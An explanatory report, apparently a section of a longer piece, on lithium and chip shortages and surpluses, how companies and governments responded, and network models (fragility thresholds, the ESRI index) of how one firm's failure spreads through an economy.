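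Battery and lithium prices fell sooner than BloombergNEF had forecast. In December 2022, it predicted that battery packs would cost $152 per kWh in 2023 and that lithium would become cheaper only in 2024. Packs cost $139 per kWh in 2023. The Chinese spot price of lithium carbonate was about $14,500 per tonne by January 2024 and $9,400 by November, 86% below its level two years earlier. Jaskula attributes the fall in 2024 to fears of oversupply and weaker-than-expected sales of electric vehicles in the first half of the year.

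Lithium consumption grew by 29% that year. As in 2019, prices fell although the world was using more lithium than ever, because companies had prepared for even faster growth.

Many companies postponed or cancelled lithium projects in 2024. A magnesium producer in Utah stopped extracting lithium from its waste, and Australian output fell from 91,700 tonnes to 82,700. Yet world production continued to rise, with large expansions in Argentina, Chile, China and Zimbabwe.

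The difference between opening a mine and running one helps explain this. Suppose a mine spends $8,000 on each tonne of lithium carbonate it produces and needs another $6,000 a tonne to repay the cost of building it. Nobody would build the mine without expecting a price of at least $14,000. But once it is built, that construction money is already spent, so at a price of $9,400 the owner loses less by running the mine than by closing it. A falling price therefore stops new mines from being built well before it closes most existing ones.

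The slump also changed the value of precautions companies had taken during the shortage. Tesla, CATL and LG Energy Solution had invested in mining or refining to secure supplies, and in 2022 Choo quoted a prediction that other carmakers would follow. A stake in a mine guarantees some supply and protects against high prices, but the investor shares the loss when prices fall.

Cathode and cell makers also had too much capacity. Many leading makers of cathode materials have operated at a loss since 2023, according to the IEA's 2026 outlook, and competition among cell makers helped reduce the average pack price to $108 per kWh in 2025. World cell capacity had passed 4,000 GWh by the end of that year, but companies installed only about 1,700 GWh of batteries in 2025, so well over half of the capacity still appeared to be unused.

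Lithium became scarce again sooner than one would expect from these figures. At the start of 2026 it cost more than twice as much as a year earlier, though about 70% less than at its 2022 peak. The IEA cites unexpectedly fast growth in battery storage, low stocks in China and the suspension of a CATL mine as causes. Cancelled projects may also have contributed, but a lack of new mines cannot be the whole explanation, because mines produced about 10% more lithium than the world consumed in 2025.

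This rise was shorter. The Chinese price of lithium carbonate climbed from 120,000 yuan a tonne in January 2026 to about 200,000 in mid-May, then fell to 90,000 in November, according to *碳酸锂重挫，三个月跌近50%，发生了什么？* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper Securities Times. Baystreet.ca's *Lithium Prices Sink To Five-Month Lows Amid Oversupply Jitters* reports that idled mines had begun to restart by July. A company can restart a mine much faster than it can build one.

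Average pack prices still rose by 5% in 2026, to $117 per kWh, the second annual increase since BloombergNEF's records began. Kothari reports in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* that prices rose by 23% for stationary storage packs but only 2% for electric vehicle packs. Tariffs, new taxes and strong demand for storage contributed to the increase. In 2022, BloombergNEF had predicted that packs would cost less than $100 per kWh by 2026.

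## 2022–2025: the chip surplus and the attempts to prevent another shortage

The chip shortage began to turn into a surplus in mid-2022, a few months before lithium prices started to fall. In July, while many carmakers were still waiting for parts, TSMC warned that its customers had stockpiled too many chips and might use up their reserves before ordering again. Fortune (2022) reported that TSMC expected inventories to take a few quarters to return to a healthier level.

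Device makers had started the year by building up stocks to protect themselves against the shortage, according to the research firm Gartner (2023). Inflation and rising interest rates then reduced spending on computers and phones. By the fourth quarter, an index of chip inventories in Gartner's *Navigating the Dynamics of the Chip Market* (2023) had moved from shortage to moderate surplus. The distributor Astute Group cites an analysis by the bank UBS that put stocks about 40 days above their median, the highest level in more than a decade.

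Chip orders fall much more than chip use when customers run down their stocks. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that the car industry ordered 10–20% more chips than it needed during the shortage. Suppose the cabinet plant uses 100 chips a day but orders and receives 115 for a year, which leaves it with about 5,500 spare chips. If its sales then fall by 10%, it needs 90 chips a day. If it uses up the spare chips over six months, it takes 30 a day from its store and orders 60. Its orders have fallen by 48%, although it uses only 10% fewer chips.

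### Too much memory, too few car chips

The surplus was largest in memory chips, which go into nearly every computer and phone. Inventories more than tripled to a record three or four months' supply, according to SCMP's *Semiconductor giants are losing money on every chip*. Less than a year earlier, memory companies had claimed that better management would spare them their usual booms and busts. Gartner's *Market Share Analysis* (2024) reports that their revenue fell by 10% in 2022 and by another 35.8% in 2023. A collapse in prices caused part of the decline, so the number of chips sold fell by less than revenue.

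Total chip revenue fell by 11.7% in 2023, to $530 billion, a larger fall than the 6.5% Gartner had forecast that February. But sales of car chips rose by 23.7% to a record $42.2 billion, and sales of microcontrollers rose by 11.4%, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Semiconductor Sales Decrease 8.2% in 2023; Market Rebounds Late in Year* (2024).

Lead times differed just as much. The table combines Susquehanna Financial Group's averages, reported in SemiMedia's *Chip lead times were significantly shortened in December 2022* (2023), with figures for power chips from KrASIA, microcontrollers from Electronic Design, and car chips from TechInsights' *Automotive Semiconductor Lead Times* and *Tracker*.

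| Chips | Period | Lead time in weeks |
|---|---|---|
| All types, average | Before the pandemic | 10–15 |
| All types, average | May 2022 | 27 |
| All types, average | December 2022 | 24 |
| High-performance microcontrollers | 2022 | Up to 60 |
| Power chips | November 2022 | 39–64 |
| Car processors and controllers | Late 2023 | Almost 22 |
| Car chips, average | Early 2024 | 14.3 |

These averages depend on whose orders they cover. Bain's *The Chip Shortage Recovery Has Turned a Corner*, which uses other data, puts the average lead time at 27 weeks in January 2023, down from 36 a year earlier. Both sources show average lead times falling. Lead times for power chips, however, were 31–51 weeks in May 2022 and were still growing six months later, when most others were shrinking.

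Chips for cars stayed scarce because demand kept rising and few companies had invested in making more. An electric car needs about $1,600 worth of chips, more than three times as much as a petrol car. NXP had sold all the industrial and automotive chips it could make through the end of 2023, even as its consumer business shrank.

### What a larger stock costs

By then, companies had tried many ways of coping with the shortage. In *Responding to the ripple effect from systemic disruptions*, Kravchenko, Gruchmann and colleagues (2024) used published information to examine five cases from the car and electronics industries between 2020 and 2022. They put the shortage's triggers in sequence, compared the cost and effectiveness of companies' countermeasures, and drew a causal loop diagram, which uses arrows to show how one change leads to others and may eventually reinforce itself. Five cases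 can show how a measure works and what it costs, but they are too few to show how often it succeeds. Companies may also publicise their successes more readily than their failures.

The simplest way to guard against another shortage is to keep more chips in stock. Suppose a carmaker builds a million cars a year with $500 of chips in each. A six-month stock of chips would cost $250 million. If capital, storage and ageing cost 20% of that each year (an assumed rate), the carmaker pays $50 million a year, or $50 per car. If a shortage then cuts a year's production by 11%, as in 2021, and the carmaker would have earned $5,000 on each lost car, it loses $550 million. The stock therefore pays for itself if it prevents one such loss every eleven years.

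A company can't stockpile six months' supply of every part. At the time of the study by Simchi-Levi and colleagues, Ford spent over $80 billion a year on outside purchases. Six months' supply of everything would have tied up $40 billion and cost $8 billion a year at the same rate.

Stockpiled chips can also lose value. A company that bought memory chips early in 2022 could have bought them for much less a year later. The risk is lower for chips with long product lives. The head of Lattice Semiconductor was not worried when his company's inventory grew by 29%, because customers use its products for 15 to 20 years.

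### How Ford looked for its weak points

Simchi-Levi and his co-authors helped Ford decide which suppliers needed this protection. Their program simulated the loss of one supplier site at a time, for as long as that site would take to recover, and calculated Ford's best available response. They did not estimate the probability of each fire, flood or strike, because managers are bad at judging rare events and the harm depends mainly on how long a supplier is out of action.

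For example, suppose a carmaker builds 100 trucks and 100 small cars a day, and each needs the same sensor. It earns $10,000 on a truck and $2,000 on a car. The main sensor supplier stops for 30 days, a backup can deliver 120 sensors a day, and the carmaker has 500 in stock. The stock covers the daily shortfall of 80 for just over six days, so the time to survive is just over six days. Over the 30 days, the carmaker has 4,100 sensors for 6,000 vehicles. It loses $3.8 million if it gives up 1,900 small cars, but $11.4 million if it gives up 950 small cars and 950 trucks.

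The program assumes that Ford always finds the cheaper response, so real losses could be higher. Suppliers may also be optimistic about how fast they can recover. The researchers therefore first calculated time to survive, which needs no estimate from the supplier, and suggested that Ford question suppliers closely where that time was short.

The amount Ford spent at a supplier's site did not show how important the site was. Ford had overlooked about 1,500 sites that deserved more attention and was monitoring more than 400 whose closure would have had little effect. A two-week disruption at one of the newly identified sites could cost up to $2.5 billion in revenue. One hidden risk was a cheap sensor that many vehicles needed but Ford's buyers had largely ignored.

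The supply of cheap parts is also the hardest to protect. Ford can press a seat maker to open a second site because it is a large customer. It doesn't have that influence over a supplier it buys little from, and price competition has often left only a few makers of a cheap part. Simchi-Levi and colleagues suggest redesigning vehicles to use more standard parts, so that Ford buys more from each supplier and has more influence over it.

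Five of the nine authors worked for Ford, and the study reports exposures rather than losses avoided. A chip shortage still closed Ford plants in 2021, when the bottleneck was at foundries several tiers above the direct suppliers that the study mainly covered.

### Second suppliers and shared chips

Companies that depend on one factory usually respond by adding a second supplier. In a 2024 survey described in McKinsey's *Supply chains*, 73% of companies reported progress on dual sourcing. The buyer has to test and approve both suppliers' parts and loses some of its volume discount.

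How much a second supplier protects a buyer depends on whether both suppliers can fail together. If each has a 5% chance of a long stoppage in a given year and the causes are independent, the chance that both stop that year is 0.25%. If two percentage points of each supplier's risk come from a foundry they share, the chance is at least 2%, eight times as high. In a worldwide shortage, the second supplier may also have no chips to spare.

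Carmakers have fewer alternatives than computer makers because the car industry has no common standards for electronic components, according to Simchi-Levi and colleagues. FM magazine's *How the semiconductor shortage could last into 2024* (2022) reported that some companies redesigned their products during the shortage. Redesign requires retesting, so it works better as preparation than as an emergency measure.

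Using one chip in several products also reduces the stock a company needs. Suppose four products each need an average of 1,000 chips a month, with a standard deviation of 300. If each has its own chip and the company keeps one standard deviation of spares for each, it needs 1,200 spares. If all four use the same chip and their sales vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is 300 × √4 = 600, so 600 spares give similar protection.

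*Understanding Interactions Between Chip Architecture and Uncertainties in Semiconductor Supply and Demand* (2023) models this choice and reports that using a separate chip for each product cuts profits by more than three quarters, under its estimates of uncertainty in supply and demand. That figure comes from a model, not from companies that made the change. But sharing a chip means that some products will contain a more capable chip than they need, and that production of all four products will stop if the factory that makes the chip stops.

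### Contracts that make cancelling expensive

Long-term contracts address another cause of the shortage, which was that customers could easily cancel orders. A customer commits to buy a certain number of chips, and the chipmaker reserves capacity to make them. BMW signed such an agreement with the foundry GlobalFoundries and the chip company Inova in December 2021.

In 2023, the microcontroller maker Microchip charged customers 10% to postpone an order and 30% to cancel one, according to the contract manufacturer Jabil. A buyer that needs 100 chips, orders 120 as a precaution and later cancels 20 would pay a fee equal to the price of six chips, which adds 6% to the cost of the chips it needed. Such fees discourage the duplicate orders that had misled chipmakers.

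A customer's firm commitment to buy also makes it easier for a chipmaker to justify a new factory. But when demand falls, the customer has to accept chips it no longer needs or pay to refuse them. If it accepts them, the surplus sits in its warehouse instead of the chipmaker's. Microchip's lead times fell from 52 weeks to 26 during 2023, but lead times also fell at many other chipmakers, so the drop cannot be attributed to Microchip's contract terms.

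### How far companies can see

All these measures work better if a company knows who supplies its suppliers. McKinsey's *Supply chain risk pulse 2025* (2025) surveyed 100 companies and found that 95% could see risks at their direct suppliers, but only 42% could see them at the second tier or beyond. It also found that 58% had mapped their second-tier suppliers, but fewer than half of those companies, or at most 29% of all those surveyed, had regular direct contact with them.

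The share of companies with some view of their tier 2 suppliers had risen by 22 percentage points in a year, partly because new tariffs required companies to show where their materials came from. But it was still below its 2022 level, according to McKinsey's *Decoding disruption to reshape manufacturing footprints*, because companies had lost sight of deeper suppliers in 2023 and 2024 as the pandemic receded. With only 100 respondents, each percentage could easily be off by ten points, but the gap between the first tier and the second is much larger. Companies do recognise the problem, and in a 2026 survey by the accountancy firm KPMG they ranked risks among suppliers at several tiers second only to cyber attacks.

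Respondents told McKinsey that they lacked staff and technology for the task, that senior managers did not consider it a priority, and that direct suppliers were reluctant to introduce them to suppliers further up the chain. A direct supplier may fear that a customer who knows its sources will buy from them directly or use the information to bargain.

Researchers are trying to fill the gap with public data. *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract risks and opportunities from five companies' published documents. Of the 76,207 items it extracted, 92.6% passed an independent check. Its ranking of risks correlated only moderately with experts' rankings (0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement). Companies are also unlikely to name a tier-3 maker of cheap sensors in their reports.

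In *Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk*, Hur and Samtani (2026) trained a model on links among 15,186 companies to forecast chip firms' results. Its error in predicting revenue was 23.6% lower than that of the best alternative they tested at one quarter ahead, but only 4.4% lower at two quarters. They point out that such a warning leaves too little time to add capacity, but enough for a buyer to start approving another source.

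### Who should pay for the buffer?

The main objection to most of these measures is that companies will abandon them once they forget the shortage, because the company that holds a buffer pays for all of it, while other companies share the benefit. Suppose the chipmaker in the cabinet example could store 2,000 chips worth $5 each for $2,000 a year, and that a shortage of 2,000 chips occurs once every ten years. The chipmaker earns $2 on each chip, so the stock would save it an average of $400 a year. The plant earns $500 on each cabinet, so the same stock would save it an average of $100,000 a year. The total benefit far exceeds the cost, but the chipmaker would lose $1,600 a year if it paid for the stock itself.

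Companies in McKinsey's 2025 survey had slowly reduced their inventories over the previous three years, until tariffs led 45% of the affected companies to increase them again. Many blamed the reductions on cash flow pressure, which would lead a company to cut its inventory even if it received all the benefit of holding it. A smaller inventory can also be a sensible choice after a surplus like that of 2022 and 2023.

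The plant can pay the chipmaker to hold the stock, much as Toyota compensated its suppliers, and would gain even if it paid many times the $2,000. A company with stock can also win customers when its competitors run out. These incentives are probably strong enough for a large buyer that knows where its risks are. They are much weaker for a buyer that has never heard of the firm three tiers up, and no contract between companies covers the losses of laid-off workers or of people who pay more for a used car. In *Semiconductor supply risk management From firefighting to proactive strategy* (2025), Schadt estimates that the shortage cost the German car industry over €100 billion, yet writes that many companies are still prepared only to react to shortages. The cut-offs of Nexperia chips and Qatari helium in 2025–2026 would test how much those preparations had changed.

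*Governments’ role in the global semiconductor value chain #3*, from the German think tank SNV, argues that the emergency powers governments had proposed would be ineffective in a chip shortage, and that governments should hold industries that use chips accountable for managing their own supply chains.

### Subsidised factories

Governments have put far more effort into new factories. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provides $52.7 billion. An advanced factory costs more than $10 billion, so the whole sum would pay for about five, and the policy depends on companies investing much more of their own money.

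The law came at a bad time for that, because some of the largest American chipmakers were cutting billions of dollars from their investment plans in response to the surplus, according to EMSNow's *US chipmakers hit by sudden downturn after pandemic boom, reports FT*. Gartner expected companies to build the shells of new factories first, since these take longest, and to add machines when demand returned. That would shorten the response to a later shortage, but the factories would produce no chips until the machines were installed.

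In May 2024, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents the companies that receive CHIPS Act subsidies, and Boston Consulting Group projected that American chipmaking capacity would triple by 2032 (I-Connect007, *Global Semiconductor Sales Decrease 8.2% in 2023; Market Rebounds Late in Year*). The Act cannot have ended the car chip shortage, because lead times for car chips were back to normal by the beginning of 2024, and a factory begun when the Act passed could hardly have opened before late that year.

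The European Chips Act of 2023 aims to mobilise up to €43 billion and to double Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. If world production grows by an assumed 7% a year, it will be 1.6 times as large by 2030, so European production would have to reach 3.2 times its 2023 level. Two of the most prominent projects, Intel's €30 billion factory in Magdeburg and Wolfspeed's factory in Ensdorf, have already been cancelled. Salkić and colleagues, most of whom work at the German chipmaker Infineon, conclude that money alone is not enough.

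Even a completed factory protects local customers against only some shortages. TSMC's Arizona factory was not designed to make the older chips that carmakers lacked, and a factory that sends its wafers abroad for packaging still depends on the plants there. The owner of a new factory also needs to run it near full capacity to recover the cost, which leaves little to spare in an emergency. Governments could pay to keep some capacity idle, as they do with emergency oil stocks, but the two Chips Acts mainly support factories that are meant to run at a profit.

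## 2021–2026: calculating how far one firm's failure spreads

A government that wants to pay for idle capacity or emergency stocks must first decide which firms matter most. A firm's size can be a poor guide, just as the amount Ford spent on a cheap sensor was a poor guide to the sensor's importance. Since 2021, researchers have published two ways to calculate how far a failure spreads. One is a theoretical model of how reliable the links between firms must be for a complex economy to work. The other uses tax records to estimate what a country would lose if a particular firm stopped operating.

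### How slightly worse links can stop an economy

In *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2022) study goods that need customised inputs at many stages. A firm can produce only if, for every essential input, it has a working link to at least one supplier that can itself produce. A strike, a late shipment or a misunderstood specification can break a link. The model assumes that each link works with probability x, independently of the others.

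Suppose the cabinet plant has two possible suppliers of control chips and two of battery modules. Each of those suppliers also needs two inputs with two possible suppliers each, and so on up the chain. If any given supplier can produce with probability r, the plant's own chances follow in four steps:

- A particular supplier delivers with probability xr.
- Both chip suppliers fail to deliver with probability (1 − xr)².
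- At least one of them delivers with probability 1 − (1 − xr)².
- The plant gets both chips and modules with probability (1 − (1 − xr)²)².

With m essential inputs and n possible suppliers of each, the last expression becomes (1 − (1 − xr)^n)^m.

The firms at the upstream end use only standard goods and can always produce, so r is 1. If x is 0.9, the formula gives 98% for the next layer downstream. Putting 0.98 back into the formula gives 97% for the layer after that. In a very long chain, neighbouring layers end up equally reliable, so r has to satisfy:

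r = (1 − (1 − xr)^n)^m

Zero always satisfies this equation. For two inputs with two suppliers each, any other solution must satisfy 1/x = u(2 − u)², where u = xr. The right-hand side is at most 32/27, which it reaches at u = 2/3, so a positive solution exists only if x is at least 27/32, or 0.844. At exactly that value, r = u/x = 64/81, or 79%. The share of firms able to produce therefore drops from 79% to zero when x falls just below 27/32.

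Such a collapse requires a chain with many layers. The table shows how the share of firms that can produce changes with distance from the start of the chain.

| Chance that a link works | 5 layers | 10 layers | 20 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 0.85 | 90% | 87% | 87% | 86% |
| 0.84 | 87% | 83% | 79% | 24% |
| 0.80 | 74% | 42% | 0% | 0% |

Just below the threshold, each layer is only slightly less reliable than the one before, so the losses take dozens of layers to add up. Real chains are probably shorter, since Ford's had up to ten tiers. With ten layers, output does not collapse suddenly, but it falls much faster as links get worse. When x falls from 0.90 to 0.85, the share of working firms falls from 97% to 87%. When x falls further to 0.80, the share falls to 42%.

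The sudden collapse also requires more than one essential input. With one input and two suppliers, the positive solution is r = (2x − 1)/x², which shrinks gradually to zero as x falls to 0.5. A third essential input raises the threshold from 0.844 to 0.904, and ten inputs raise it to 0.974. Extra suppliers lower the threshold, which would be 0.647 if the plant and every firm above it had three possible suppliers of each of their two inputs.

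Elliott and colleagues calculate how much firms would choose to spend on making their links more reliable. A planner who cared about the whole economy would never leave the network near the threshold, because a tiny improvement in reliability there brings a huge gain. But firms count only their own profits, and for a range of costs and profits they spend just enough to keep the network at the threshold. At the threshold, the economy withstands separate accidents at individual firms, but a small shock that weakens every link at once, such as tighter credit or a pandemic, can make it collapse.

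The model helps explain how this can happen, but it does not show that any real economy is near such a threshold. It has no inventories, and its suppliers deliver either everything or nothing, so it cannot represent a plant that receives 60 of the 100 chips it needs.

The model also leaves out the risk that a plant's suppliers fail together, for example because they share a foundry. When Hurricane Laura hit Louisiana and Texas in August 2020, it stopped many polymer producers at the same time. *Risk Propagation in Endogenous Supply Chains* (Titton, 2024) models suppliers whose failures are correlated. If each supplier fails with probability μ, and ρ is the correlation between failures, from 0 to 1, the chance that two fail together is μ² + ρμ(1 − μ). For suppliers that each fail 15% of the time, this is 2.3% if they are independent and 8.6% if ρ is 0.5. Because a second supplier then helps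 less, firms are less willing to pay for one, which makes the network even more fragile.

Titton also finds that if firms know exactly how risky each supplier is, every firm can reduce its own risk, but large joint failures become more likely. A plausible reason is that many firms then choose the same safe suppliers. Mapping the lower tiers, as many companies are now trying to do, may therefore protect those companies more than the economy as a whole.

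### One firm's share of a country's output

The Economic Systemic Risk Index (ESRI) is the estimated share of a network's total output lost if a given firm stops producing. Diem, Borsos and colleagues introduced it in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (2021) and calculated it for every firm in a network covering all of Hungary. They reconstructed the network from value-added tax records, which list how much each firm sold to every other but not what it sold, so a firm's industry code has to stand in for its product.

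Like the British lockdown model, the index treats essential and non-essential inputs differently. It also assumes that a customer can partly replace a failed supplier if other firms in the same industry are still working. Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026), in *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, write the rule for an essential input in a form equivalent to this:

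customer's loss = share of the input bought from the supplier × share of output the supplier has lost × replaceability factor

The replaceability factor is the supplier's normal sales divided by what its whole industry can still sell, capped at 1. A low factor means the supplier is easy to replace.

Suppose in one industry firm A sells 70 units of an input, firm B sells 20 and all the others together sell 10. Customer C buys the input only from B and cannot produce without it.

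- If B fails, the rest of the industry can still sell 80 units. The factor is 20 ÷ 80, so C loses 25% of its output.
- If A fails, C loses nothing, because B still delivers.
- If both fail, the industry can sell only 10 units. Since 20 ÷ 10 is above the maximum, the factor is 1 and C stops.

If C bought half of the input from A and half from B, B's failure would cut C's output by 12.5% and A's failure would cut it by 50%, because the rest of the industry is too small to replace A. If the input were non-essential and made up 5% of everything C buys, C would lose at most 5% of its output even if both A and B failed.

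The program then repeats the calculation with C as the damaged supplier. Suppose C normally sells 50 units in an industry that sells 100, and firm D gets an essential input only from C. If only B fails, C loses 25% of its output and its industry can still sell 87.5 units. The factor is 50 ÷ 87.5, or 0.57, so D loses 0.25 × 0.57, or 14%, of its output. If A and B both fail, C stops, its industry can sell only 50 units, and D stops too.

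When a firm runs short of several essential inputs, its loss depends only on the worst shortage, whereas losses from non-essential inputs add up. Lost orders reduce suppliers' output in proportion to sales, so a firm that sells 40% of its output to C loses 40% if C stops. The program repeats both calculations until no firm's output changes by more than one percentage point. It then takes the larger of each firm's two losses and adds them up across firms, weighted by sales. The total is the index for the firm that failed first, and the program begins again with the next firm.

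### Thirty-two critical firms in Hungary

Of the 91,595 Hungarian firms in the 2017 data, 32 had an index of about 23%, while 99.8% had an index below 1%. Diem and colleagues could not name the 32 firms, but the group included firms in energy, chemicals, electronics, vehicles and machinery repair.

The 32 firms had almost the same index because their failures led to the same cascade. About two-thirds of them depended on one another so heavily that if one stopped, the others stopped too. The rest supplied this group directly or indirectly, and some were very small. A small firm can therefore become critical by starting to supply a critical firm, and stop being critical when that customer finds a second supplier. Twelve of the 32 firms in the top group in 2016 were no longer in it a year later.

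Researchers disagree about how well a firm's size predicts its index. In Hungary, size is a reasonable guide to the index for most firms but a poor one for the firms with the highest indices, which differ in size by a factor of about 10,000. *Reconstructing Large Scale Production Networks* (2025) compares three simple predictors and finds that sales work best but still predict a single firm's index poorly. In the worst case, the prediction was wrong by about half the largest index in the network.

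The figure of 23% depends heavily on which inputs count as essential. Diem and colleagues assumed that manufacturers cannot do without any of their physical inputs. In the survey behind the British lockdown model, by contrast, analysts rated only about 15% of inputs as essential. When Diem and colleagues treated every input as essential, including services, 66 firms had an index of about 42%. When they treated none as essential, the group of very risky firms disappeared.

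For comparison, the drop in vehicle output during Jaguar Land Rover's shutdown took 0.17 percentage points off British GDP in September 2025. Jaguar Land Rover may be less central than the 32 Hungarian firms, and Britain has a larger economy. Even so, a 23% loss from one firm's failure would be far outside recent experience, so the index is probably more useful for ranking firms than for predicting how much a country would lose.

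### When two firms fail together

Disasters often hit several firms at once. Fialkowski and colleagues examined whether two failures together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. They used 2015 tax records covering 86,385 firms in Ecuador and the 3.4 million links between them, along with the ratings of essential inputs from the lockdown research. In this network, 64 firms had an index above 80%. The researchers excluded the 95 firms with an index above 10% and looked for dangerous combinations among the rest.

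The most extreme pair is two firms that repair metal products, one with 94.3% of its industry's sales and the other with 2.4%. Their joint failure would reduce national output by 94%, which is 257 times the sum of their separate effects (0.36%).

The reason is the same as in the example with A and B. The small repair firm supplies one of the 64 most critical firms. If it fails alone, its customer can easily replace it. If its large competitor fails too, the small firm's replaceability factor rises to about 74%. The critical customer then fails, and so does most of the network.

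The record estimate, that Ecuador's economy would lose 94% of its output if two repair firms closed, is hard to believe. It may reflect the survey's rating of repair services as much as the structure of the economy, because the lockdown model, which relies on the same survey, also exaggerated the effect of losing repair workers.

The paper's example of the network around Ecuador's seafood industry is more convincing. The failure of the largest cargo-handling firm would reduce output by 6.5%, and the failure of the fifth-largest by 0.2%. If both failed, output would fall by 35%, about five times the sum of the separate losses. This is plausible because ships and lorries are hard to load without cargo handlers, and customers of one firm would naturally turn to the others. Market share alone would not have identified this pair. If the two largest cargo handlers failed, output would fall by only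 6.7%, slightly less than the sum of their separate effects.

When two firms fail together, the damage can be smaller than the sum of the damage from each failing alone, because the losses overlap. A cabinet plant that has lost half its chips and half its modules can still build half its cabinets, just as if only the chips were short.

The two firms can be in different industries. In one case, the failure of a boiler maker cuts the output of the soft-drinks industry by 27% and stops a small drinks firm that supplies a critical customer. The customer can find another supplier unless the drinks firm with 60% of the market also fails. The effects of the two failures meet in a shared industry, as they do here, in 17 of the 32 pairs whose joint failure would cut national output by more than half.

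Strong amplification is very rare. Among two million random pairs of firms, only 2,836 (0.14%) did more than four times as much damage by failing together as the sum of the damage from their separate failures, and most of those did very little damage in total. No random pair that reduced national output by at least 1% did more than twice that sum.

Fialkowski and colleagues looked for dangerous pairs by simulating the joint failure of 200,000 random groups, half with 500 firms and half with 100. They kept the groups whose joint failure did at least three times as much damage as the sum of their members' separate failures. They then removed one firm at a time from each group to see whose absence reduced the damage by more than a tenth. Out of more than 3.6 billion possible pairs, they found 30 whose joint failure would cut national output by over 80%. Averaged over all pairs, a joint failure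 does only 0.71% more damage than the sum of the two separate failures.

Checking every pair directly is still impractical. *ESRIcascade.jl* (Devetak and Klimek, 2026) describes software that cuts the time to calculate the index for 100,000 firms from 16 hours to 7 minutes. At that speed, checking 3.6 billion pairs would take about six months, compared with 67 years for the older program.

The average is of little use for estimating the effects of disasters, because disasters do not hit firms at random. A flood or an epidemic closes neighbouring firms, as Covid-19 did with Malaysia's chip-packaging plants, and trade restrictions can stop many suppliers of the same product.

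### What the index leaves out

In the index's calculation, firms adapt very little. Prices do not change, so a critical factory cannot outbid others for scarce parts. Firms cannot import replacements. They also hold no inventory, so the index would count a loss in full even at a plant whose stock outlasted the shortage. The replaceability factor roughly allows for switching suppliers, but no firm adds a new one.

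The tax data are yearly totals, so they also cannot show whether a cascade would take a week or several months. Fialkowski and colleagues therefore advise reading their results as an upper bound on the damage if a cascade spreads slowly enough for firms to adjust.

However, this upper bound is not strict, because some simplifications understate the losses. The index treats suppliers with the same industry code as interchangeable, but a maker of memory chips cannot easily replace a maker of microcontrollers. It also calculates shortages and lost orders separately, so it misses cascades that switch from one to the other, such as when a plant that lacks chips stops buying modules.

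Data on sites and products can change the estimates considerably. In the network of Japanese manufacturing sites described earlier, shocks spread further than in the network of firms. According to *Beyond Firms and Industries* (2024), there were only 17% more sites than firms, and the denser links between sites might have been expected to give buyers more alternatives. The researchers inferred from product data which sites supplied which.

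Diem and colleagues simulated the same 18% loss in Hungary's electronic components industry in three ways, as an equal cut at all 69 firms, as the closure of one firm, and as a 59% cut at another firm. The three shocks look identical in industry statistics but affected other industries very differently. Two randomly chosen firms in this industry had a 56% chance of buying from entirely different industries and an 85% chance of selling to entirely different ones.

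A follow-up study, *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks* (2023), describes how to construct many firm-level shocks that match a single industry-level one, which gives a range of possible losses. This matters for any forecast built on industry data, including the lockdown model, which reported a single number.

National tax records also leave out supply links between foreign firms, which is a serious gap for a small exporter such as Hungary and for any country that imports its chips. Chakraborty, Reisch and colleagues (2021), in *Inequality in economic shock exposures across the global firm-level supply network*, estimated how much one country would lose if a random firm in another country failed. Poorer countries faced much more risk from firms in rich countries than rich countries faced from firms in poorer ones, and the most exposed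 fifth of the world's population carried about 90% of the total risk. The direction of these results is more reliable than their magnitude, because the cascade rule ignores substitution and the study measured a firm's size by its number of links instead of its sales.

### Lowering the risk by swapping suppliers

Holding more stock or paying for a second supplier costs money. In *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring*, Zelbi, Ialongo and Thurner (2025) tested a cheaper option, in which firms keep roughly the same number of suppliers but buy from different ones.

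Their program picks two supply links at random that connect the same two industries, such as two bottle makers that each supply a drinks company, and swaps the customers. Each buyer still gets the same amount of every input, and no firm's total sales may change by more than 20%. The program then recalculates the average ESRI of all firms. It always keeps a swap that lowers the average. If the swap raises the average, the program keeps it with this probability:

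chance of keeping the swap = e^(−β × increase in average ESRI)

If β is 3,200 and a swap raises the average by 0.03 percentage points, the program keeps the swap 38% of the time. Accepting some bad swaps helps because a better arrangement may be reachable only through a slightly worse one. The program raises β as it runs, so it becomes less likely to keep bad swaps.

The researchers tried this on small parts of the national networks, each with around 1,000 firms. The average index fell by 50% in Ecuador's soft-drinks network, 42% in Ecuador's seafood network, 33% in Hungary's car industry and 16% in Hungary's food production. Random swaps with no preference for lower risk left the average within about 10% of its original level. Real networks are therefore about as risky as random ones that meet the same production limits. This is what one would expect if firms choose suppliers without considering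 the risk to everyone else.

Zelbi and colleagues argue that such changes are feasible because firms often change suppliers, and about 55% of supply links disappear within a year. But the links that disappear easily are probably not the ones that cause cascades. A carmaker can change its stationery supplier in a day but usually needs months to test a new chip. The study does not estimate the cost of switching, and it leaves out distance and differences in quality. Its program also minimises the damage from single failures, so it may leave dangerous pairs like those in Ecuador untouched.

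More selective changes might be cheaper. Diem and colleagues suggest requiring a backup supplier for every critical product the riskiest firms buy, or making those firms hold minimum stocks. If the 32 Hungarian firms are the critical ones, such a rule would affect very few companies. Devetak and Klimek report that ESRI results informed a June 2026 study of supply-chain risk by Britain's Government Office for Science. However, only a few countries can monitor their supply networks firm by firm, and they don't let companies see the data, so a small supplier has no way of knowing that much of a country's output may depend on it.

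## 2024–2026: how AI's demand for memory chips caused shortages elsewhere

Phone and computer makers began running short of memory in late 2025 because companies building AI data centres wanted the same manufacturing capacity and could pay more for it. Unlike the simulated cascades described above, this shortage did not begin with a firm stopping production. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90% of the world's DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, an article from the American think tank CSIS. Their factories were running normally, and Micron forecast in its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) that the industry would ship about 20% more DRAM in 2026, measured in bits.

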